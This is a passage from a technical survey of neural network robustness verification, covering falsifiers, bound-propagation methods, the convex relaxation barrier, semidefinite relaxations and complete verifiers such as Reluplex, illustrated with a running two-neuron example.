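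They then compared six falsifiers (five gradient attacks and TensorFuzz, which mutates inputs at random) with verifiers of the time, allowing one hour per problem. The table shows the number of problems for which at least one tool of each kind found a violation.

| Problems | Number | Verifiers | Falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering networks for a car (DAVE) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Relations between MNIST scores | 20 | 17 | 20 |
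| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The 82 violations on the car networks included all 33 that the verifiers found. The median time to find a violation, across all falsifiers and problems, was 16 seconds. The attacks' median time barely rose with network size, from 20.2 seconds on a car network with 10,277 neurons to 20.7 seconds on one with 82,669. Neurify, the only verifier that found violations on the smaller network, ran out of memory on the larger one.

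The verifiers scored zero on DroNet because they could not process its residual connections, which skip over layers. Leading verifiers now support these connections, so some of the attacks' advantage has disappeared. The MNIST requirements also covered every possible image, including noise, so a violating image need not look like a digit. The car networks are better evidence for the attacks, since one verifier could run on both networks and still found far fewer violations than the attacks did.

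No attack was best in every case. DeepFool, a gradient attack, found 44 violations on the smaller car network and none on the larger, possibly because it ran with default settings. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first violation.

Shriver's newer tool, Agate, merges all the cases into one model and runs an attack and a verifier in parallel. Ladner and colleagues report that a last-minute bug made Agate output invalid counterexamples in the 2026 competition. Running the network on each returned input exposes this kind of error.

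### Searching without gradients

Some engines use only the network's outputs. They work with any activation function, and a flat region does not stall them.

*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik and colleagues, 2021) uses the specification to guide its search. If the property requires one output to stay below another, the paper's tool, FFN, looks for inputs that make the first output as large as possible. It draws random samples from the box of permitted inputs and stops if one violates the property. Otherwise, it keeps the best samples, picks one input coordinate at random, and narrows the box along that coordinate to exclude the worse samples. It then samples again from the smaller box.

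In the running example, the property requires B to score less than A, so FFN maximises the score of B. Suppose the first three samples at radius 1.5 are these:

| Sample | Score of B |
|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1, −0.2) | 2.0 |

None reaches 2.5. The best sample has x1 = 1, so if FFN picks x1, it raises the lower limit of x1 to a random value that excludes the other two samples, say 0.8. Counterexamples fill about 9% of the original square and about 39% of the new box, so the next samples are much more likely to hit one. An unlucky cut can also remove counterexamples, so FFN restarts with new random numbers if a run fails.

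Das, Mohalik and colleagues tested FFN on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs. They report that FFN found a counterexample wherever nnenum, a complete verifier, had reported a violation. They give times for 43 combinations of network and property on which FFN succeeded in more than 90% of runs. FFN was faster than nnenum on 40, and in one case it took half a second while nnenum took 50 seconds.

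Many of these problems were easy, however. On 25 of the 43, FFN needed fewer than 150 samples on average, which is less than one round, so most of those runs ended before the box had shrunk. On six, the first sample was a counterexample. The property-directed part of the method matters more for the hard cases, such as one that took 69,740 samples and 19 seconds.

ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs, and random changes are weak in high dimensions. In the tests of DNNF, TensorFuzz, which changes inputs at random, was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu but found no counterexamples on the car networks, which have 30,000 inputs. In the earlier example of 784 pixels with slopes of 0.01, a step along the gradient's signs raises the loss by 0.784. With random signs, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 0.028.

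SobolBox, a 2026 engine by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, puts more effort into each search. According to the description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, it first checks for violations at the points of a Sobol sequence, which cover the box more evenly than random points. If it finds none, it takes the points with the most extreme outputs and improves them with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate points moves towards the best ones found so far. A local optimiser then refines the results, and a decision-based attack searches around them.

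SobolBox can then report "unsat", which is unusual for a falsifier. It records the lowest and highest value it has seen for each output, and answers "unsat" if no combination of values within these ranges would violate the property. This is not a proof, because the true ranges may be wider. In the running example at radius 1.5, a search that had seen no score for B above 2.4 would report "unsat", although B scores 3 at (1.5, 0). A verifier's relaxation contains every output the network can produce, whereas SobolBox's ranges are based only on the outputs it found. Its description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", and in this report's terms they count as "unknown".

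### Trying the likeliest wrong label first

Verifying the robustness of a ten-class classifier on an input means checking nine wrong labels, and a counterexample for any one of them disproves robustness. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Guo, Wan and colleagues therefore start with the label most likely to yield one. They quickly compute bounds on every class's score over the norm ball, then rank the wrong labels by "affinity", the highest score a label might reach minus the lowest score the correct class might have.

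In one example, the correct class scores between 1 and 14. One rival scores between 4 and 24 and ranks first, with an affinity of 23. Another scores between −4 and 8 and ranks second, with an affinity of 7. The method discards a third because it can score at most 0, which is below the correct class's minimum of 1. The ranking depends on the radius. For one image of the digit 7, the method discarded every rival at radius 3 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), ranked the digit 3 first at radius 5, and ranked the digit 9 first at radius 7.

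Guo and colleagues added this step to four verifiers and divided the time saved by the time still needed. The largest ratio was 218, for DeepZ, whose time on 100 MNIST images fell from 2,362 seconds to about 11. All of that saving came from discarding impossible labels, because DeepZ had proved all 100 images robust and there was nothing to falsify. Neurify already discards such labels, so its results isolate the effect of the order. Its largest ratio was 4.55.

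The gain shrinks as the radius grows because counterexamples exist for more labels. On another network at radius 25, DeepZ took 203 seconds without the extra step and about 209 with it.

### Alternating search and proof

Ordering also matters between search and proof. Charon, a tool that Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization + Abstraction*, describe, alternates between them.

1. It runs PGD to find the lowest margin in the region. If that margin is zero or negative, it returns the counterexample.
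2. Otherwise, it tries to prove the region safe with a relaxation.
3. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each part.

When its search finds no counterexample, Charon uses the lowest margin found, its location and the gradient there to decide how precise a relaxation to use and where to split the input region. Anderson and colleagues tuned these choices automatically on 12 ACAS Xu problems.

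Cutting the region helps the search for counterexamples as well as the proof. In the running example at radius 1.5, a quarter of random starts stall because both neurons are off, and all of those starts have a negative x1. After a cut at x1 = 0, almost every start in the right half leads to a counterexample.

At radius 1 there are no adversarial examples for PGD to find, and proving this requires splitting the square. In a horizontal strip where x2 lies between c and d, h1 is at most 1 + d and h2 is at most 1 − c, so the margin is at least 0.5 − (d − c). For the whole square this bound is −1.5, which is too low to prove robustness. Halving the range of x2 three times gives eight strips of height 0.25, each with a margin of at least 0.25, so the classifier is robust at radius 1.

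Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with two complete verifiers, Reluplex and ReluVal, on 585 robustness problems for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The problems allowed only brightening of pixels that were already bright. Charon found counterexamples for 123 problems, Reluplex for one and ReluVal for none. Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex when proofs are also counted. The comparison does not show how many of the 123 counterexamples a single run of PGD would have found before Charon split the input region.

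Charon can return a "violated" verdict without finding a true counterexample. PGD may miss a counterexample however small the region becomes, so the procedure might never end. To guarantee that it stops, Anderson and colleagues let it return any input whose margin is below a small positive number δ, even though such an input may still have the correct label.

Verifiers now commonly search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then computes bounds, and NNV also searches first.

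### Falsifiers in repair

A falsifier's speed matters most when someone needs many counterexamples in a row. Counterexample-guided repair alternates between finding a violation and retraining the network to remove it, until a verifier proves that none remain. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, tested whether a falsifier should search for the early counterexamples. They repaired an MNIST network 50 times, each time making it robust on a different group of 25 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. They ran a form of PGD first and called the verifier only when PGD found no more counterexamples.

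PGD found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier. Combining the two was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs, while the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. A falsifier cannot fully replace the verifier, because only a proof can end the repair. The verifier also often found violations that PGD had missed.

PGD generally failed to find counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks. SpecAttack, a falsifier that searches the whole input region, found them about ten times as fast as the verifier. But it shortened network repair less than Boetius and colleagues expected, because it sometimes led to more rounds of retraining or slowed the final proof. It gave no advantage on MNIST because its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

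## Proving robustness by bounding every neuron

If an attack or falsifier finds no counterexample, the verdict remains "unknown". One way to prove robustness is to compute limits on every neuron's value that hold throughout the norm ball, then use them to derive a lower bound on the margin. The methods below differ in how tight this bound is and how much computation it takes. All of them are incomplete, because a bound of zero or less leaves the verdict at "unknown".

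The running example is a useful test case at ε = 1 because the network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.5 at the input (1, 0). Any negative lower bound on the margin must therefore come from the method's imprecision.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value and computes both from the limits of the layer before. To find the highest input a neuron can receive, it takes the upper limit of every value with a positive weight and the lower limit of every value with a negative weight. The lowest input uses the opposite limits. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, write the lower limits of a layer, leaving out its constants, as

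l' = W₊ · l + W₋ · u

where l and u are the limits of the previous layer, W₊ contains the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network a few times.

In the running example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so both neuron inputs lie in [−2, 2] and both neuron outputs lie in [0, 2]. The margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, the verdict is "unknown". As at radius 0.5, the bound is loose because no input maximizes both neurons at once, and the intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on x2.

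The bound for a radius ε is 2.5 − 4ε, which certifies radii below 0.625, half the critical ε of 1.25. Bounds are looser in deeper networks because loose limits in one layer widen the limits in the next.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of unknowns e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, so the zonotope captures how their values are related. In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the neuron inputs are z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. So far, this description is exact.

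ReLU is not linear, so the method encloses each unstable neuron between two parallel lines. If the input z ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the lines are

u/(u − l) · z ≤ h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, they are z/2 and z/2 + 1. A new unknown for each neuron covers the gap between them:

- h1 = ½ + ½e1 + ½e2 + ½e3
- h2 = ½ + ½e1 − ½e2 + ½e4

In the sum h1 + h2, the two e2 terms cancel, leaving 1 + e1 + ½e3 + ½e4. This is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5. That lower bound is 1 higher than the interval bound, but the verdict is still "unknown".

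Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe several verifiers that use this shape. The early verifier AI² used zonotopes but approximated ReLU more loosely than its successor DeepZ, which introduced the parallel lines above. Zonotopes are still in use. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two tools built on them, PyRAT and CORA. CORA processes zonotopes in batches on a graphics processor.

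### Linear bounds carried backwards

The lower of the two parallel lines wastes space. At z = −2 it allows h = −1, although a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative value. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) therefore let the lower line have its own slope. For an unstable neuron they use

- the upper line h ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l), which runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u);
- the lower line h ≥ α · z, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

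The interval determines the upper line, which is the lowest straight line that stays above ReLU throughout the interval. Choosing the lower line's slope α involves a trade-off, since α = 0 is exact for negative inputs and α = 1 is exact for positive ones. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no relaxation.

The method then works from the output back to the input.

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
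2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin.
3. Express that layer's inputs in terms of the neurons one layer earlier, and repeat step 2 there. Continue until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting function, A · x + c, over the norm ball. For the ℓ∞ ball around x0, the minimum is A · x0 + c − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of A takes the place of ‖A‖₁.

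Step 2 requires l and u for every unstable neuron, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on each neuron's input, layer by layer. According to Salman and colleagues, the amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. However, the method needs no optimisation solver and works on quite large networks.

In the running example, h1 and h2 both have weight −1 in the margin, so both upper lines apply:

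m ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 − (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

This method gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic because it takes the worst case only once, after the x2 terms have cancelled, instead of at every layer. For radius ε, the bound is 2.5 − 3ε, which certifies radii below 0.833.

### α-CROWN: tuning the lower line

CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope of each lower line by looking at that neuron alone. The area between the line and the ReLU function is

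α · l²/2 + (1 − α) · u²/2,

which is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l, and at α = 0 if u is less than −l. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the function the relaxation error.

A small area does not guarantee a good final bound, because later layers may depend on only one part of it. In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2, so every slope gives an area of 2. The lower limit on class B's score, h1 + h2, still depends on the slope. Both weights are positive, so the limit uses both lower lines. If they share a slope α, the limit is the minimum of α · (z1 + z2) = 2α · x1 over the square, which is −2α. A slope of 1 gives −2, the zonotope's slope of ½ gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives 0, which is the true minimum.

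α-CROWN treats all the slopes as variables and raises the final bound by gradient ascent. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, break the treatment of each layer into three steps: find an interval for every neuron input, replace ReLU with lines whose slopes are adjustable, and carry the result backwards. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the optimiser can stop at any time and the bound is still sound.

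Chiu and colleagues show that the best slopes reach the exact minimum over the box formed by a layer's intervals. Any remaining looseness in a layer comes from the box itself, which includes combinations of neuron inputs that never occur together. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, applies the method. It optimises the intermediate layers' bounds jointly with the final bound, then splits the problem into cases.

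Tuning α cannot improve the bound on the margin in the running example. The bound uses only upper lines, which have no adjustable slope, so it stays at −0.5.

### The triangle linear program

The methods above allow only one lower line per neuron. A linear program, an optimisation problem in which every condition is linear, can include both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These two bounds and the upper line enclose a triangle in the plane of z and h. A solver searches for the lowest margin over all inputs and neuron values that satisfy these bounds for every neuron.

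The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU function on the interval, so no convex description of h in terms of z alone can be tighter. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Convexity makes a minimum much easier to find.

Even so, the linear program gives a margin of −0.5 for the running example. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive an input of 1, and the triangle allows each output to be anything from 1 to 1.5. The solver picks 1.5 for both, so the margin is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. In the real network, both neurons output 1 at this input, and the margin is 0.5.

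### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to a class of verifiers. They put the existing methods based on linear bounds into one framework, in which each layer has its own convex relaxation. No method in the framework can give tighter bounds than the best relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle program. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

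The barrier also covers verifiers that work quite differently, through what optimisation theory calls the dual problem. These let each neuron input differ from the sum that defines it, and charge a price for the difference. In the running example, the quantity to minimise becomes

2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + p · (z1 − x1 − x2) + p · (z2 − x1 + x2)

where z1 and z2 can take any value in [−2, 2]. Both brackets are zero in the real network, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin for any price p. A price of 0 gives the interval bound, −1.5. The best price is 0.5, and it gives −0.5 again. Salman and colleagues proved that the best prices always lead to the same bound as the best layer-wise relaxation, for ReLU and for other common functions such as the sigmoid.

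They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to find its tightest lower and upper limits, and then one more for each wrong class. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with certified accuracy in the last three columns. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour. The fast method carries linear bounds backwards through the network, with slopes set by a rule.

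| Training | ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact solver | Triangle program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

On the adversarially trained network, the triangle program certified about ten percentage points more of the test images than the fast method, but it took a lot of computation. The exact solver certified a further 27 points, so at least 27% of the test images were robust but could not be certified by any method subject to the barrier. The gap nearly vanished on the network with certified training, which had been trained using the same kind of bounds. The barrier is therefore a much smaller problem for networks trained with verification in mind.

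A second experiment bounded the critical ε for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD's upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that linear programs could certify. With certified training the ratio was below 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. PGD may have missed closer counterexamples, which could account for part of the gap. In the running example the ratio is also 1.5 (1.25 against 0.833), but the relaxation causes the entire gap.

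Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness in the bounds. The method relaxes each layer over a box, which ignores relationships between neurons in the same layer. Errors in early layers widen the boxes in later ones. Each unstable neuron also adds error, which a verifier can remove by splitting the problem into cases.

### Using more than one neuron's input

The barrier holds for relaxations that relate a neuron's output h only to its input z. Because z is a sum, it discards information about the individual values that enter it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relates h to all of those values.

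The running example shows why this helps. Throughout the square, h1 ≤ 1 + x2, because h1 equals x1 + x2 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and neither exceeds 1 + x2. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum. Each of these inequalities concerns a single neuron, so some methods that treat neurons one at a time can pass the barrier. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm with such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible algorithm limited by the barrier.

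Multi-neuron relaxations add conditions that link the outputs of several neurons. In the running example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2. This sum and difference both lie between −2 and 2, so the pair (z1, z2) fills a diamond with half the area of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The diamond excludes the corner (2, 2), and h1 + h2 is at most 2 within it, which again gives the exact margin of 0.5.

Such conditions take time to compute, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of a layer. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them only for a small subset of neurons. It selects these neurons by the rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules identify neurons with loose bounds.

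Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) found in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, a limit they call a "universal convex barrier". These relaxations can be made complete by adding a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons to the network or by dividing the input region into convex pieces. Adding neurons does not make single-neuron relaxations complete.

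The first remedy works because the looseness depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examined which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation can bound exactly. For functions of one variable made of straight pieces, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can exactly bound some network for every convex function, but interval bounds cannot. Multi-neuron relaxations can exactly bound a single-layer network for every such function, convex or not.

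### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues used a different description of ReLU. The equation h = max(0, z) holds exactly when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h · (h − z) = 0.

The third condition contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot express. A semidefinite program treats each product of two variables as an unknown entry in a matrix. In the real network, each entry is the product of two numbers. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. Each variable thus becomes a vector, and its value is the component of that vector along a fixed unit vector that represents the number 1.

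To illustrate the method, Raghunathan and colleagues used the same two neurons as the running example, and showed that the semidefinite program beats the triangle program on them. The bound at ε = 1 can be derived by hand, writing |v| for the length of a vector v:

1. The input limits become |x1| ≤ 1 and |x2| ≤ 1.
2. The condition h1 · (h1 − z1) = 0 places h1 on a sphere with centre z1/2 and radius |z1|/2. Its value is therefore at most half the value of z1 plus |z1|/2. The same holds for h2.
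3. Adding the two, h1 + h2 is at most the value of x1 plus ½(|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|).
4. The squares of the last two lengths add up to 2|x1|² + 2|x2|², which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2.
5. Hence h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the margin is at least 0.086.

The bound is positive, so the verdict at radius 1 is "proved", with no need to split the square. These are the results for all the methods at a general radius:

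| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 1 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes, CROWN, α-CROWN, triangle program | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.5 − (1 + √2)ε | 0.086 | 1.035 |
| Joint-input or two-neuron conditions | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The semidefinite bound's advantage over the triangle program can grow with the size of the network. For a layer of n neurons and n inputs with random weights of +1 and −1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the triangle program's upper bound on the sum of the neurons grows at least in proportion to n², while the semidefinite bound grows only in proportion to n^1.5. For a single neuron, however, the triangle program is tighter.

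They also tested both methods on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. None of the three networks had been trained with this semidefinite relaxation.

| Network | Upper bound from PGD | Semidefinite program | Triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to limit its gradients | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| Trained with linear-program bounds | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Adversarially trained | 91% | 82% | 0% |

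The zero in the last row is partly due to how the test was run. That network has several hidden layers, and both methods used interval bounds for the intermediate layers. These bounds are much looser than the limits Salman and colleagues computed. The first row is clearer evidence of the barrier because that network has a single hidden layer, where interval bounds on the neuron inputs are exact. About 75% of its neurons switched between on and off for a typical image, compared with 20% in the second network.

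Each semidefinite program took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with five minutes for the linear program. Memory use also rises quickly because the matrix has an entry for every pair of variables. Earlier methods of this kind solve a separate program for every wrong class. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) add variables that select the most dangerous wrong class, so one program covers all the wrong classes. They also shrink the problem by removing stable neurons.

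### The doubly non-negative relaxation

The semidefinite program reaches its bound of 0.086 at a point where the matrix entry for the product of h1 − z1 and h2 − z2 is about −0.21. Neither factor can be negative in a real network, so their product cannot be either. The doubly non-negative relaxation excludes such points by representing each neuron with h and h − z and requiring every entry in the matrix of products to be at least zero, in addition to the semidefinite condition.

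*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) derived this relaxation from an exact formulation of the verification problem, in which the matrix must be a sum of products of non-negative vectors. That condition is convex, but checking whether a given matrix satisfies it is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative condition is easier to check but slightly weaker, so it can allow a solution whose parts violate some of the inequalities even though their weighted sum satisfies them.

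In *(DNN)^2* (August 2026), Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested the relaxation on networks with two inputs and random weights. On networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, their method matched the exact minimum in 95% of queries. The standard semidefinite bound left large gaps, which grew as the networks became wider or deeper.

The main obstacle is the memory and computing time required. In a separate timing test, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the large matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. This left far fewer unknowns, and the solving time grew much more slowly.

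The smaller problem is no longer convex, so the solver can stop at a local minimum whose value is higher than the relaxation's true minimum. Using that value as a lower bound could produce a false proof. Depending on the network, the solver found the true minimum in 84% to 100% of queries. To confirm a result, Zhang and colleagues search for a mathematical certificate that no lower value exists. In their experiments, they did this by solving another semidefinite program as large as the original, although they expect faster searches to be possible. They also leave open whether the relaxation is as tight on larger, trained networks, and results on random networks with two inputs offer little evidence about an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs.

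### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Another line of work keeps the speed of linear bounds and borrows only one idea from semidefinite programming to improve bounds for the ℓ2 norm, where bound propagation is particularly weak. Suppose we replace the square in the running example with an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, which is a disc. Each neuron input then ranges from −√2 to √2, and the upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2. This bound is loose because the lines hold over the whole box of input ranges, whose corners are at distance 2 from the origin, while the pair (z1, z2) stays within a disc of radius √2. A bound that only has to hold on that disc can lower the constant from √2 to 1. Then h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the margin bound rises from 0.086 to the exact value of 0.5.

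*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives linear bounds from a semidefinite program. The method adds only one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program has n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. In the best case, the constant term in these bounds shrinks by a factor of √n.

Chiu, Chen and their co-workers compared the methods on 200 images per network. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, with about 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, in an average of 73 seconds. PGD gave an upper bound of 72.5%. Some of this success came from the networks, which they had retrained so that their scores change slowly. A crude calculation based on that property alone certified 47.5%. A full semidefinite program finished in reasonable time only on the smallest MNIST network, where it certified 53% of images and took about 18 minutes on average.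 SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% on the same network in 2.5 seconds.

SDP-CROWN works less well on networks without this special training. It encloses the possible inputs of each layer in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix generally tilts the ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted ellipsoid in a new aligned one can add a lot of empty space. The affine-image method that Chiu and Zhang's group published in November 2026 keeps the tilted ellipsoid. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without the special training, it raised certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound.

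## Complete verifiers: exact encodings and branch and bound

A relaxation can return "unknown" for a robust input however long it runs. A complete verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into cases, each of which fixes every unstable neuron as on (the input passes through unchanged) or off (the output is zero). Within each case, the network is linear and its smallest margin is easy to compute. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so the running example has four. One MNIST network with certified training has about 121 unstable neurons on an average image at ε = 0.1, which would give more than 10^36 cases. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid examining most of these cases.

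### A Boolean formula as a robustness question

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running the network. Finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

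The proof turns the formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. The clause "p or q or not r" then becomes one neuron:

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

This is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails, so the sum of these neurons over all clauses is 0 exactly when the whole formula holds.

Inputs between 0 and 1 cause a problem, because setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause neuron 0, whatever the formula. The network needs a penalty for such values. A suitable one for each variable x is x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. (The penalty printed in the paper accepts every value from 0 to 1, but the result holds with this one.)

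Let class A score the sum of all the clause neurons and penalties, and let class B always score 0. At the input where every variable is 0.5, the network predicts A. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around that input contains every combination of values from 0 to 1. The margin reaches zero somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula has a solution. Since a tie counts as a failure, a verifier that could decide every robustness question quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

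This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks rarely resemble logical puzzles, and a complete verifier can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to days to check one.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, keeps a current value for every variable. It repairs one violated bound at a time until all the bounds hold or it can show that they cannot all hold. Reluplex extends this method to ReLU. It stores each neuron's input z and output h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). It later corrects the mismatch by changing z or h. This may violate another constraint, which it repairs next.

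In the running example at radius 1.5, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 to be at least 2.5. One possible run goes as follows.

1. Every value starts at 0. The sum h1 + h2 is too small, so Reluplex raises h1 to 2.5.
2. Now h1 does not match z1, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises z1 to 2.5. Because z1 = x1 + x2, the inputs must change too, for instance to x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1.
3. This makes z2 = x1 − x2 = 0.5 while h2 is still 0, so Reluplex raises h2 to 0.5.

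All conditions now hold, so (1.5, 1) is a counterexample with a margin of −0.5. Reluplex did not need to split on either neuron, because it splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex reduces the number of cases in two other ways. It uses its equations to tighten the bounds on each variable during the search. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others as on or off. It also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight splits is responsible, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

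Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five possible instructions to an aircraft, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Together they take up less than 3 MB, and they were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour time limit, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two each. Gurobi was fast on queries that did not require it to split into cases and ran out of time on the rest.

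They then checked ten properties that the designers might want. Two of them require that a network never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they apply, in about 11 hours in total. A third property limits one score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four, after about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. For another property, it found an input on which a network's output differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations.

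The team also tested robustness around five inputs to one network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger ball usually makes more neurons unstable, so the number of possible cases rises with the radius. All these runs used floating-point arithmetic, with checks on the rounding error but no guarantee of soundness.

### The mixed-integer encoding

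A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU network exactly, and existing solvers can then search for the smallest margin. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) made this approach fast enough to determine whether a classifier is robust on each image in the MNIST test set.

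For an unstable neuron with an input z between l and u, the encoding adds one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a

If a = 0, the last condition gives h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z cannot be positive. If a = 1, the third condition gives h ≤ z, so h equals z and z cannot be negative. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect, because z lies between l and u. Stable neurons do not need the variable a.

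In the running example at ε = 1, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. The program is to minimise 2.5 − h1 − h2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, a1 and a2 each 0 or 1, and

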